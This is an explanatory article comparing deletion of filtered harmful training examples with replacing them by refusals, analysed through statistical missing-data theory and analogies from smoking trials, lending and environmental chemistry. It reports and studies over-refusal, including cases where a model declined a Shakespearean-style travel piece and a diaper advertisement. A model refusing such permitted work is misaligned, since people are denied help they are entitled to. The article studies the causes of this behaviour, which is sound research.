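# Replacing Filtered Training Data with Refusals: What Language Models Learn About Harm

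## Deleting a harmful example and replacing it with a refusal

Language models learn to produce text from examples such as web pages, computer code, and question-and-answer conversations. Some of these examples are harmful, so developers run safety filters that mark each text as safe or unsafe. When a filter flags a prompt and its answer as unsafe, the developer can delete both, or keep the prompt and replace the answer with a refusal, which is called refusal substitution. Either method keeps the harmful answer out of the training data, but the resulting models can behave differently, both toward people who ask for something harmful and toward people who do not.

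*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one speaker says they hate everyone and asks whether this is acceptable, and the other answers, "I accept that I hate you too." The filter flags the exchange. Deletion would remove all of it, but the paper's method of substitution keeps the first speaker's remark and replaces the answer with a proposal to talk about something else, in this case Party City, a chain of party-supply shops. The researchers also used a canned refusal, a fixed sentence that does not depend on the prompt, which began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." Both replies are less blunt than a present-day chatbot's refusal but serve the same purpose.

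A developer could instead rewrite the answer so that the second speaker asks what has gone wrong. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite whole web pages in this way. One page displayed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, above an invitation to post comments. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it came out of racism. Rewriting preserves the most information but takes the most work, since every flagged text needs its own replacement.

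### How a model learns from an example

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 23.8 trillion tokens for one recent model, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far fewer examples, typically prompts paired with the answers the developer wants.

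In both stages the model's task is to predict the next token. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training algorithm compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the correction: when the model makes mistakes, the algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, which engineers call weights. For fine-tuning, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

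$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{k=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer with tokens numbered 1 to *n*, *D* is the dataset, |*D*| is the number of examples in it, and *p* is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The sum shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the training answers.

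Deletion removes the pair (*x*, *y*) from *D*, so the formula no longer includes that prompt. Substitution keeps *x* but replaces *y* with a refusal, so training makes a refusal more probable after *x* and after prompts the model represents similarly. The refusal counts in the formula exactly as a real answer would, which is why the practice resembles what statisticians call imputation, filling a gap in a dataset with a substitute value.

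### What filters get wrong

The crudest filters are lists of forbidden words. Most newer ones are classifiers, models that score each text for harmfulness, and the developer picks the score above which a text counts as unsafe. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, applied this method at the AI company Anthropic to text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document, deleted those above the threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Lowering the threshold deletes more dangerous material but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (random guessing would score 25 percent), and accuracy on harmless tests did not fall significantly.

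Their experience also shows how hard it is to evaluate a filter. The classifier that scored best on test documents written by other models did not help when they added it as a second check on the real corpus. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

Every filter flags some harmless texts and misses some harmful ones. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) introduces HarmFormer, a classifier for web pages. It has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 on toxic pages, so about one in eight of the pages it flags as toxic are not, and it misses about one in five toxic pages.

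The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One of the lists, a catalogue of sexual vocabulary, flags any sentence that contains a listed word, whatever the context. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, this list flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters had flagged. This figure is not an estimate of the everyday error rate, because the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The filters can also miss harmful text. All four passed 2,948 sentences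 that MD-Judge, a separate safety model, classed as toxic or demeaning, though some of these are probably harmless because MD-Judge raises false alarms too.

When the filter misses a harmful answer, the answer stays in the data whether the developer deletes flagged examples or replaces them with refusals. When the filter flags a harmless example by mistake, deletion removes only that example, which will rarely matter unless such mistakes cluster on a subject or a group of people. Substitution instead trains the model to refuse a harmless prompt.

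This can happen even when the filter makes no mistake. Xu and colleagues replaced the reply whenever the filter flagged either the reply or the remark before it. An innocent question that once drew a rude answer is therefore paired with a change of subject, and the rude answer that triggered the replacement is no longer in the data.

Engineers call the resulting refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and some papers call it exaggerated safety or false refusal. The classic trigger is a prompt that resembles a harmful request only in its wording, such as a programmer's question about how to kill (stop) a running Python process. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports two odder refusals by SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues trained. It declined to use a Shakespearean style in writing about a trip to Japan, on the ground that the style was inappropriate, and it declined to design a diaper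 advertisement because it would not help with children's products. SafeLM's training combined deletion, rewriting, refusal dialogues and warning tags, so we can't tell from these two cases which method caused the refusals.

### Why developers substitute, and where

Despite that risk, Xu and colleagues, in one of the early explicit statements of the substitution method, argued against simply deleting harmful examples. A model trained only on clean conversation, they said, has no example of how to respond to abuse. Their chatbots often copied words from the other speaker, so a model trained without insults might well repeat one. As evidence that chatbots face abuse, they cite Hill and colleagues, who found in 2015 that people used almost thirty times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person. Xu and colleagues therefore "baked" safe replies into the training data,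 and report that the resulting chatbot was safer than other generative models and no less engaging. They also sampled altered and unaltered examples at different rates, because in a sufficiently foul corpus the altered ones would crowd out normal conversation, so the amount of refusing in the data was partly their choice.

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) renew the objection that removing toxic text limits a model's ability to recognise such text and respond well to it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that deleted text related to biological threats from pretraining data, offers a hypothesis, which it labels as speculation, about when deletion works. Deletion seems to give durable protection against unwanted knowledge, because a model cannot easily reconstruct what was removed. It seems not to protect against tendencies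 such as toxicity or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, because these require no precise knowledge.

Researchers studying fine-tuning now commonly replace harmful answers with refusals, often using examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts with answers, many of them harmful. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took harmful prompts from BeaverTails and a similar collection and built matched pairs of training sets. One set in each pair kept the harmful answers, and the other replaced them with predetermined refusals. The prompts, the harmless examples, their order and the training settings were identical. The team then measured how closely the change in each model's weights resembled the change in models trained purely to comply with harmful requests. As the share of harmful prompts grew, the resemblance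 increased in the models trained on harmful answers. In the models trained on refusals, it stayed much lower and mostly declined. The difference therefore came from the answers, not from mere exposure to harmful prompts.

*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal drawn at random from twenty, such as "I must decline that request," to keep the model from fixing on a single wording. The twenty refusals mean much the same thing, and none depends on the prompt. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) uses translated BeaverTails prompts in two ways. For ordinary fine-tuning, it replaces the harmful answer with a refusal. For preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers, it uses the refusal as the preferred answer and keeps the original harmful one as the answer to avoid. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026)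 includes a model trained on fixed refusals among its comparisons, and cites formulaic refusals as the reason for developing a method with more varied ones.

Web pages used for pretraining have no prompt to pair with a refusal, so Maini and colleagues created prompts. They scored pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model turn those scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues. In these, a user asks for something harmful, such as malware or help with a fraud, and an assistant declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reused the dialogues in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* to test whether it matters when in pretraining a model is trained on them. The dialogues are a cross between substitution and rewriting because each refusal gives a reason that fits the request.

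### Substituting refusals and adding them

Large developers often filter pretraining data and teach refusals separately, which is easy to confuse with substitution. For example, when Reflection trained Beam, released in November 2026, its filters deleted or redacted personal data and sexual content during pretraining without putting refusals in their place. Safety training came later and used a separate set of prompts, made up of direct harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that look harmful. In each round, the team trained a model, generated prompts to make it misbehave or refuse needlessly, and added the ones that worked to the next round's data.

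The answers were also new. A model given Reflection's safety policy wrote several candidates for each prompt, and a second model discarded those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Safety examples made up 1.6 percent of the fine-tuning data for a specialised safety model, whose behaviour Reflection later merged into Beam. In the company's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

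NVIDIA used a similar approach for its model Nemotron 3 Super. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the safety data combine prompts from existing safety collections with new ones, some written to provoke over-refusal. Software first assigns each prompt a type of response: information about a helpline, a refusal with a brief reason, or an answer to the harmless part of the request. A model then writes a response of that type, and a final filter deletes any synthetic response that still looks unsafe.

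Both companies add refusals to the training data rather than replacing filtered examples with them. In true substitution, the filter chooses which prompts receive a refusal based on their original answers, so its false positives and false negatives affect what the model learns to refuse. When a developer adds refusals, people or models choose the prompts, usually because the prompts themselves are harmful, and the developer can include similar but harmless prompts with proper answers. The developer also chooses the proportion of refusals, which can be small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up roughly 5 percent of the training examples and the model answered about 95 percent of toxic prompts safely.

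Most experiments on refusal training add refusals in this way. Their results show how refusals affect a model, but they may understate the problems caused by letting a filter choose the prompts. Even the literal swaps on BeaverTails start from prompts that researchers collected because they were harmful, whereas a developer who filters ordinary conversations can't be sure that the flagged prompts are harmful.

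In the earlier example of the speaker who hates everyone, deletion leaves the model with no example of such a remark, so it must rely on whatever it learned from friendlier conversations. Substitution gives it an example, but one that fits many rules. The model could infer that it should change the subject when the other person is hostile, whenever the word "hate" appears, or whenever someone asks for approval. A rewritten answer in which the second speaker asks what is wrong would rule out some of these rules and suggest others. What rule about harm does a model infer from each treatment?

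## Filtered answers as missing data

A filter that removes an answer from a dataset creates missing data, a problem statisticians had studied for decades before anyone filtered a chatbot's training conversations. Data also go missing when people skip survey questions, patients drop out of medical trials, or laboratory instruments fail to register small traces of a chemical. An analyst can drop the incomplete records or fill the gaps with a substitute, much as a developer can choose between deletion and refusal substitution. Statistical theory shows that this choice depends mainly on why the values are missing and how close the substitute comes to them, though it can't predict exactly which rule a neural network will infer from the resulting data.

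### Three kinds of missing data

The statistician Donald Rubin published the standard classification of missing data in 1976. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) explains it with a survey in which everyone gives their age but some people leave out their income. Incomes are *missing completely at random* if the omissions have nothing to do with either age or income. They are *missing at random* if older people are less inclined to state their income but, among people of the same age, the omissions do not depend on how much they earn. The name is misleading because the omissions do follow a pattern, but the recorded ages account for all of it. Incomes are *missing not at random* if, among people of the same age, those who earn more are less inclined to state their income.

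For a filter, let *x* be the prompt, *y* the original answer, and *M* = 1 when the filter flags the pair. Then the answers are missing

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{completely at random if}\quad & P(M=1\mid x,y)=P(M=1)\\
\text{at random if}\quad & P(M=1\mid x,y)=P(M=1\mid x)\\
\text{not at random if}\quad & P(M=1\mid x,y)\ \text{still depends on } y \text{ once } x \text{ is known.}
\end{aligned}$$

No useful safety filter flags examples completely at random. If a filter reads only the prompt, the answers it removes are missing at random, because any two answers to the same prompt are equally likely to be removed. A filter that also reads the answer produces answers missing not at random. For example, it removes an abusive reply to a remark but keeps a polite reply to the same remark, so the remaining replies are no longer a fair sample of what people said. Xu and colleagues used a filter of this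 second kind, which acted if either the remark or the reply was offensive.

The flagged share, *f(x)*, is the fraction of original answers to prompt *x* that the filter flags. If the filter reads only the prompt and applies a fixed rule, *f(x)* is either 0 or 1. When it is 1, deleting the flagged answers leaves none for that prompt, and a model trained on the remaining data has to generalize from similar prompts. If the filter reads answers, *f(x)* can be anything from 0 to 1.

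### Two biases

The simplest thing to estimate from incomplete data is an average. Suppose that a share *m* of the values is missing, that the observed values average *A*, and that the missing ones would have averaged *B*. The true average is

$$\mu=(1-m)A+mB.$$

An analyst who deletes the incomplete records reports *A*. One who fills every gap with a constant *c* reports (1 − *m*)*A* + *mc*. Subtracting the true average from each gives the two errors:

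$$\text{deletion: } m(A-B)\qquad\qquad \text{substitution: } m(c-B)$$

Both errors grow with the share of missing values. Substitution gives the smaller error only when *c* is closer to *B* than *A* is, meaning that the constant is a better guess at the missing values than the observed average.

If a fifth of the people in a survey withhold their income, and those who answer earn 30,000 on average while those who don't earn 60,000, the true average is 36,000. Deleting the incomplete records gives 30,000, which is 6,000 too low. Filling the gaps with zero gives 24,000 and doubles the error, while filling them with 50,000 gives 34,000 and cuts the error to 2,000. But an analyst who picks 50,000 needs some reason to think that people who withhold their income earn more than those who answer.

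When values are missing at random, the same formulas apply within each group of people who share the same recorded data. Among sixty-year-olds, for example, *A* equals *B*, so deletion introduces no error, while filling in any constant other than *B* does. Deletion still changes the mix of ages in the sample, but it preserves the relation between age and income. Preserving such relations matters for language models because they learn how answers depend on prompts, not just the average answer. If a filter reads only prompts, deletion leaves the surviving answers to each prompt unbiased, though some prompts may have no answers left.

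### What a constant does to variation

A well-chosen constant can rescue the average and still damage everything else. If the observed values have variance $\sigma_A^2$ and the missing ones have variance $\sigma_B^2$, the variance of the complete data is

$$(1-m)\sigma_A^2+m\sigma_B^2+m(1-m)(A-B)^2.$$

Substitution removes the middle term, because copies of a constant do not vary, and replaces *B* with *c* in the last term. The data therefore look more uniform than they are, even when *c* is a perfect guess at the average, *B*. A constant far from *A* can instead inflate the variance.

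Environmental chemists constantly face this problem. Their instruments can't measure concentrations below a detection limit, so the laboratory reports only a bound, such as "less than 2", and analysts customarily substitute half the limit. These values are missing because they are small, so they can't be treated as missing at random. *Evaluation of regression methods when immunological measurements are constrained by detection limits* (Uh, Hartgers and colleagues, 2008) makes the same point about blood tests.

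Half the limit is often a reasonable guess at the average of the hidden values. Cameron, in *Benefits of Monte Carlo Imputation of Non-detects in Environmental Data*, notes that it is exactly right on average if those values are spread evenly between zero and the limit, in which case *c* equals *B* in the terms above. Helsel (2022), in *Two Things I've Learned in 43 Years of Environmental Statistics*, accepts that the method gives reasonable averages when there is a single detection limit, but shows that it can distort other statistics. In one of his examples, filling in 60 percent of the values this way reduced the standard deviation from 1.02 to 0.84. In another, with two detection limits, the correlation between two variables fell from 0.81 to 0.55, because the substituted values form flat lines unrelated to the other variable.

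Replacing measurements below the detection limit with half that limit can also create a false trend. Detection limits fall over the years as laboratories improve, so the substituted values fall too. Helsel shows that data from a river whose pollution never changed can therefore have a statistically significant downward trend, caused only by better instruments.

Helsel's most striking example concerns thiamethoxam, a pesticide, in pollen from beehives in Ontario. A standard t-test after substitution found no significant difference between two stages of plant growth (p = 0.059), whereas a test designed for values below a limit found a highly significant one (p = 2 × 10⁻¹³). The discrepancy can't be attributed to substitution alone, because the type of test also changed, and Helsel warns in the same talk that t-tests perform badly on skewed data like these. Still, he concluded in *Fabricating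 data* (2006) that substitution should be rare and is generally unacceptable in research. This advice has had limited effect, and *Statistical methods for handling nondetected results in food chemical monitoring data* still lists substitution as the most common approach.

### Smokers who drop out

In trials of methods for quitting smoking, many participants never answer the final questionnaire. Researchers usually count them all as smokers. In an informal survey in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, around 80 percent of trial reports did so.

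The rationale for the convention is that people who have succeeded like to say so, while people who have failed may be embarrassed, but the evidence for this is thin. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism* traces it to a hospital study with only fifty missing participants, and finds no reason to assume that people in an internet trial behave the same way.

Suppose two treatments each have a true quit rate of 30 percent, and 10 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second drop out for reasons unrelated to smoking. Counting the dropouts as smokers gives quit rates of 0.9 × 30 = 27 percent and 0.6 × 30 = 18 percent. The first treatment then appears 50 percent more effective than the second, only because fewer of its patients dropped out. Deleting the dropouts from the data gives the correct 30 percent for both.

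But if every dropout really had gone back to smoking, the verdict would be reversed.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 10% | 40% |
| Quit rate among those who answer | 30% | 30% |
| Estimate after deletion | 30% | 30% |
| Estimate counting dropouts as smokers | 27% | 18% |
| True rate if dropout is random | 30% | 30% |
| True rate if every dropout smokes | 27% | 18% |

The first four rows are the same under both assumptions, so the analyst cannot tell from the observed data which method is right and has to know something about the people who left.

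The error can be large enough to matter in practice. *Interpreting the Outcomes of Automated Internet-Based Randomized Trials* considers a treatment with a true quit rate of 20 percent. The convention gives 14 percent if 70 percent of participants respond, which is within the range for a nicotine patch, but 8 percent if 40 percent respond, which is within the range for a placebo. When dropout is similar in both groups, the comparison between them is still fairly accurate, and a large review from the medical research network Cochrane, *Pharmacological and electronic cigarette interventions for smoking cessation in adults*, defends the convention on that ground. As a rule, the same review does not assume that dropouts had no serious side effects, because a side effect may be the reason they left. But most trials did not report how many people they had asked about side effects, so the reviewers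 usually had to divide by everyone who had enrolled, which in effect assumes that dropouts had none.

An analyst who doesn't know why people dropped out can still test how much the result depends on the reason. In *Analysis of binary outcomes with missing data*, Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas (2007) re-examined a trial of 489 smokers that tested whether adding group meetings to a television programme and self-help booklets helped people quit. When they counted everyone missing as a smoker, the meetings appeared to help. They then assumed that missing people were more likely to be smoking than those who answered, but not certain to be. The benefit remained only when they set the odds of smoking five times as high among the missing, an assumption they call extreme. For example, if 70 percent of those who answered were smoking, about 92 percent of the missing would have to be smoking too.

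### Rejected borrowers

Lending is the closest analogy to filtering training data, because a classifier creates the gaps in both. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but never learns whether the rejected ones would have. When it trains its next scoring model, it can leave the rejected applicants out or, as some lenders do, label them all as defaulters. *RMT-Net* (2022) describes the rejected applicants' outcomes as missing not at random. By Rubin's definition, that is true only if the bank's decision reflected something about the applicant's prospects beyond the recorded data. If the bank strictly follows a scoring model that uses only recorded data, the outcomes are missing at random, as they are when a filter reads only the prompt.

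Usually nobody can check which approach is better, but *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) used data from Kreditech, a German lender that had given 1,967 people small loans without scoring them first. The researchers trained models on 39,579 accepted applications, with or without 18,047 rejected ones, and measured how well each model ranked borrowers by risk. They used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

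| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC on accepted applicants | AUC on people who got loans unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| Labelled as defaulters | 0.733 | 0.680 |

The fixed label seemed to help slightly on the usual test, which uses accepted applicants. But it seriously hurt performance on people who had received loans without being scored, a group more like the full set of applicants. Across many models, performance on the first test had almost no correlation with performance on the second. A developer who checks a language model only on prompts that passed the filter could be misled in the same way.

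The constant label was probably right for most of the rejected applicants, since 66 percent of the unscored borrowers defaulted, against 39 percent of the accepted ones. (The unscored group must have been unusual in some other way too, because even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the rate for all applicants would have been only about 58 percent.) The label probably did harm because giving it to every rejected applicant trains the new model to reproduce the old model's rejections. The new model can't learn which of those applicants were good risks when all of them are labeled as defaulters.

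More sophisticated guesses did little better than leaving out the rejected applicants. The researchers' own method, which labels only the rejected applicants whose outcomes a simple model predicts with confidence, reached 0.807.

### Filling gaps without a constant

Rubin's remedy, *multiple imputation*, fills each gap several times with plausible values drawn at random from a model that predicts the missing value from the rest of the record. The analyst runs the analysis on each completed dataset, averages the results, and adds the variation between them to the stated uncertainty. Josse and colleagues give a small example of why this works better than filling in an average. Let *X* be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let the outcome be *X*² plus some noise. When *X* is missing, filling in its average of ½ predicts an outcome of ¼. Drawing many possible values, squaring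 each and averaging gives ⅓, which is correct. But multiple imputation depends on the model that supplies the draws. If the values are missing not at random and the model doesn't account for this, the draws will come from the wrong distribution.

A *missingness indicator* is an extra column that records which values were missing. It is useful when missingness is itself informative. For instance, doctors may be unable to test a critically ill patient, so a missing result predicts how the patient will fare. Some developers put similar tags on flagged text in training data.

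In *inverse probability weighting*, the analyst deletes the incomplete records instead of filling them in, and gives each remaining record a weight of 1/π(*x*), where π(*x*) is the probability that a record like it survives. If one in four records of some kind survives, each survivor counts four times. Credit researchers estimate π(*x*) by training a second model to predict which applicants the bank accepts. The method corrects for gaps that depend on recorded data, but it needs at least a few survivors of every kind, so it can't make up for a filter that removes every answer of some kind.

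In 2022, OpenAI used a form of weighting for its image generator DALL-E 2. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company removed violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set its filters to catch nearly everything objectionable, and they removed about 5 percent of the data, most of it harmless. The company then compared models trained with and without the filters. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model tended to draw men, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. The likely reason was that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and that of "man" by only 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that the original data contained more sexualised pictures of women and that its classifiers were biased.

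To explain the correction, the company imagines a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the contribution of each dog picture to the training loss restores the balance. For real images there is no such neat list of categories, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and weighted each picture by

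$$w=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid \text{image})}.$$

A picture with a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak. A very strong one could learn the filter's exact rule and would then give every surviving picture the same weight, since all of them had passed the filter. A weaker classifier detects only that the filter removes many pictures of a certain broad type, so the survivors of that type get more weight. After the correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1 percent of their original values. OpenAI acknowledges that word counts are a rough measure of bias, but it also reports that the retrained model's pictures came much closer to the unfiltered model's.

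Weighting restored the representation of women without restoring the pornography. A developer who filters conversations could use it to keep a sensitive subject from becoming underrepresented in the data, provided that enough good answers on the subject survive and the developer has kept a record of what was deleted. For the next version, OpenAI also addressed the cause by making its filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

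### When a constant is harmless

Some research seems to show that fixed substitutes do no harm. Josse and colleagues proved that if some of the *inputs* to a prediction are missing at random, an analyst can replace them with almost any constant, provided it is the same in training and in use. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible learning algorithm, the predictions will still be the best possible. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to almost all ways of filling in the gaps and to every kind of missingness, including missing not at random.

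For example, a lender might write zero wherever an applicant has left out their income. From thousands of these records, and the record of who repaid, an algorithm can learn how likely people who leave the question blank are to repay. The zero is a terrible estimate of their income, but that doesn't matter because it works as a label for "missing". The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and Le Morvan and colleagues warn that with limited data, a crude substitute can make the relation jagged and hard to learn. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) nevertheless starts from the same theoretical conclusion, that good prediction does not require good imputation.

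In refusal substitution, though, the input is present and the answer, which the model learns to predict, is missing. Both proofs assume that the outcome is always known. The algorithm can learn what an income of zero means only by checking its predictions against the true repayment records. If the lender writes "default" wherever a repayment record is missing, the algorithm has no way to correct its mistakes, and more data of the same kind only make it more certain. Kreditech's rejected applicants are an example. Helsel also cites Thompson and Nelson, who found in 2003 that substituting half the detection limit for missing *outcomes* makes the estimated effects of other variables too small and understates the uncertainty.

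### A refusal is not an estimate

An obvious objection is that a survey analyst wants to know the missing income, but a developer who has removed instructions for making a nerve agent does not want to recover them. The refusal was never an estimate of the missing answer, so it makes no sense to criticize it as a poor one.

The objection is correct about what the developer wants, so *B* should be redefined as the right answer to each flagged prompt, whatever the original answer was. If someone asks for the nerve agent, the right answer is a refusal, so *c* equals *B* and substitution introduces no error, as with the dropouts who really are smoking. If someone asks an innocent question and gets an obscene reply, the right answer is a helpful one, and a refusal is as wrong as a "smoker" label on somebody who has quit. Substitution therefore introduces bias wherever the right answer was not a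 refusal, whether or not the developer wanted the original answer.

With this definition, we can use the two formulas to compare the methods. Suppose that a filter flags 10 percent of the exchanges in a dataset, that 80 percent of the flagged prompts deserve a refusal, and that 2 percent of the others do and already get one. Refusals should then make up 9.8 percent of the answers. Substitution gives 11.8 percent, which is 2 points too high, and deletion gives 2 percent, which is 7.8 points too low. If only 30 percent of the flagged prompts deserve a refusal, the correct figure is 4.8 percent, so substitution is 7 points too high and deletion 2.8 points too low. The two methods do equally well when about half the flagged prompts deserve a refusal, assuming that a needless refusal is as bad as a missing one. Few developers would accept that assumption for prompts about nerve agents. The averages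 also hide the fact that substitution's errors are all on harmless prompts, while deletion's are all on harmful ones.

A model that perfectly reproduces the filter's decisions is of interest only so far as those decisions were right. This holds even if a developer says the target was always "the original answer, or a refusal if the filter flags it", which makes substitution correct by definition. Similarly, *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* observes that a smoking trial can define its outcome as "smoking or missing" and so avoid any assumption about the dropouts, but that the result is of little clinical interest, because quitting improves people's health whether or not they report it.

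Developers can find out how often the flagged prompts called for a refusal, and they can do so more easily than most people with missing data. Kreditech had to lend money to people who would probably not repay it in order to get its missing data. Developers still have the flagged prompts and answers, so a few annotators could read a random sample and record how many called for a refusal.

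## What a model learns from substituted refusals, in theory

Nobody can predict exactly what a neural network will learn from a dataset, but it is fairly easy to work out what a perfect learner would do, meaning one with unlimited data and the lowest possible training loss. All of a perfect learner's faults come from the data, so if it refuses a harmless request after refusal substitution, a developer can't expect a bigger or better-trained model to fix the problem.

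### The two fitted distributions

For any prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's frequency in the training data. Suppose 30 percent of the training answers to a prompt are refusals, and consider only whether an answer is a refusal. A model that gives refusal a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives it 0.3 has the lowest possible loss, 0.61. A model that learns the training data perfectly therefore refuses this prompt 30 percent of the time, whether or not refusal is warranted.

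Let *p(x)* be the share of the original examples that have prompt *x*, and *g(y | x)* the distribution of the unflagged answers to it. As before, *f(x)* is the flagged share for that prompt, and *F* is the flagged share of the whole dataset. Finally, *r(y)* is 1 if *y* is the canned refusal and 0 otherwise. The distributions that a perfect learner fits then follow from the loss formula by simple algebra, rather than from any published study of refusals:

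$$\begin{aligned}
\text{deletion:}\quad & p_{\text{del}}(x)=\frac{p(x)\,(1-f(x))}{1-F}, & p_{\text{del}}(y\mid x)&=g(y\mid x)\\
\text{substitution:}\quad & p_{\text{sub}}(x)=p(x), & p_{\text{sub}}(y\mid x)&=(1-f(x))\,g(y\mid x)+f(x)\,r(y)
\end{aligned}$$

Deletion leaves the unflagged answers unchanged, but prompts whose answers the filter flags more often become rarer in the training data. Substitution keeps every prompt as common as before, and the model refuses prompt *x* with probability *f(x)*, the fraction of answers to *x* that the filter flags. When it doesn't refuse, it draws its answer from the same distribution as a model trained with deletion.

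If *f(x)* is 1, deletion removes the prompt, so *g(y | x)* is undefined. A perfect learner could then refuse the prompt or comply with it and have the same loss either way.

The formulas correspond to two kinds of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) writes the total shift as the sum of *covariate shift*, a change in the mix of inputs, and *concept shift*, a change in the output that goes with a given input. Deletion causes covariate shift because people still send harmful prompts after those prompts are removed from the training data. Substitution avoids this but causes concept shift wherever a refusal is not the right answer.

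Deletion also changes the mix of answers to a given prompt if the filter's decisions depend on those answers. Safety filters are usually meant to do this, but the results can be very bad when they miss harmful answers. Suppose every original answer to a harmful prompt was harmful and the filter missed 5 percent of them. Deletion leaves only the missed answers, so a perfect learner gives a harmful answer every time. If refusals had replaced the caught answers instead, it would refuse 95 percent of the time.

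### Copying the filter

Since the refusal rate after substitution equals the flagged share, the model has in effect copied the filter. Xu and colleagues intended this, and describe the safety classifier as "distilled" into the chatbot, which a developer can then release without a separate filter that users might remove. The model also copies the filter's errors, and it has less information than the filter had. The filter classified finished answers, whereas the model usually begins a refusal before it has written anything else. It can only reproduce the rate at which the filter flagged people's answers to such a prompt.

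If the filter reads only prompts, a model that learns its training data perfectly will either always refuse a given prompt or never refuse it. If the filter also flags only prompts that deserve a refusal, the model will refuse no others. Any over-refusal in a real model must then come either from the filter's errors or from generalization, where refusal spreads from flagged prompts to others that the model represents similarly.

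If the filter classifies answers, over-refusal can occur without either cause. Suppose three of the ten replies to a question about contraception are obscene, and the filter flags exactly those three. A perfect learner would refuse the question 30 percent of the time after substitution, but would always give a sensible reply after deletion. For harmless prompts of this kind, substitution makes the model less helpful than deletion does and no safer, because removing the obscene replies was enough.

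There is some experimental evidence that neural networks copy errors in this selective way. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to label 50,000 small pictures as either animals or objects, after changing the label of 30 percent of the cats to "object". Cats made up a tenth of the pictures, so only 3 percent of all the labels were wrong. The trained network called roughly 30 percent of new cats objects and labeled other animals almost normally, although its training labels never identified which pictures showed cats. It could have ignored such a small amount of noise or spread its errors over all the animals.

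This was an image classifier trained until it fitted every label exactly, so the result may not carry over to a language model that sees most of its examples once. Still, it suggests that a network can pick out the group that a filter treats badly even when nobody has marked that group in the data.

### A worked example

The following invented dataset shows how the formulas work on a realistic mixture. Of its 100,000 examples, 5,000 have harmful prompts, and the filter flags all of them. Another 10,000 have sensitive but legitimate prompts, for example about medicines or extremist movements, and the filter flags 30 percent of these. The other 85,000 are ordinary, and the filter flags 0.2 percent of them.

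| | Harmful | Sensitive but legitimate | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 5,000 | 10,000 | 85,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged examples | 5,000 | 3,000 | 170 | 8,170 |
| Examples left after deletion | 0 | 7,000 | 84,830 | 91,830 |
| Share of the data after deletion | 0% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Refusal rate after substitution | 100% | 30% | 0.2% | 8.2% |

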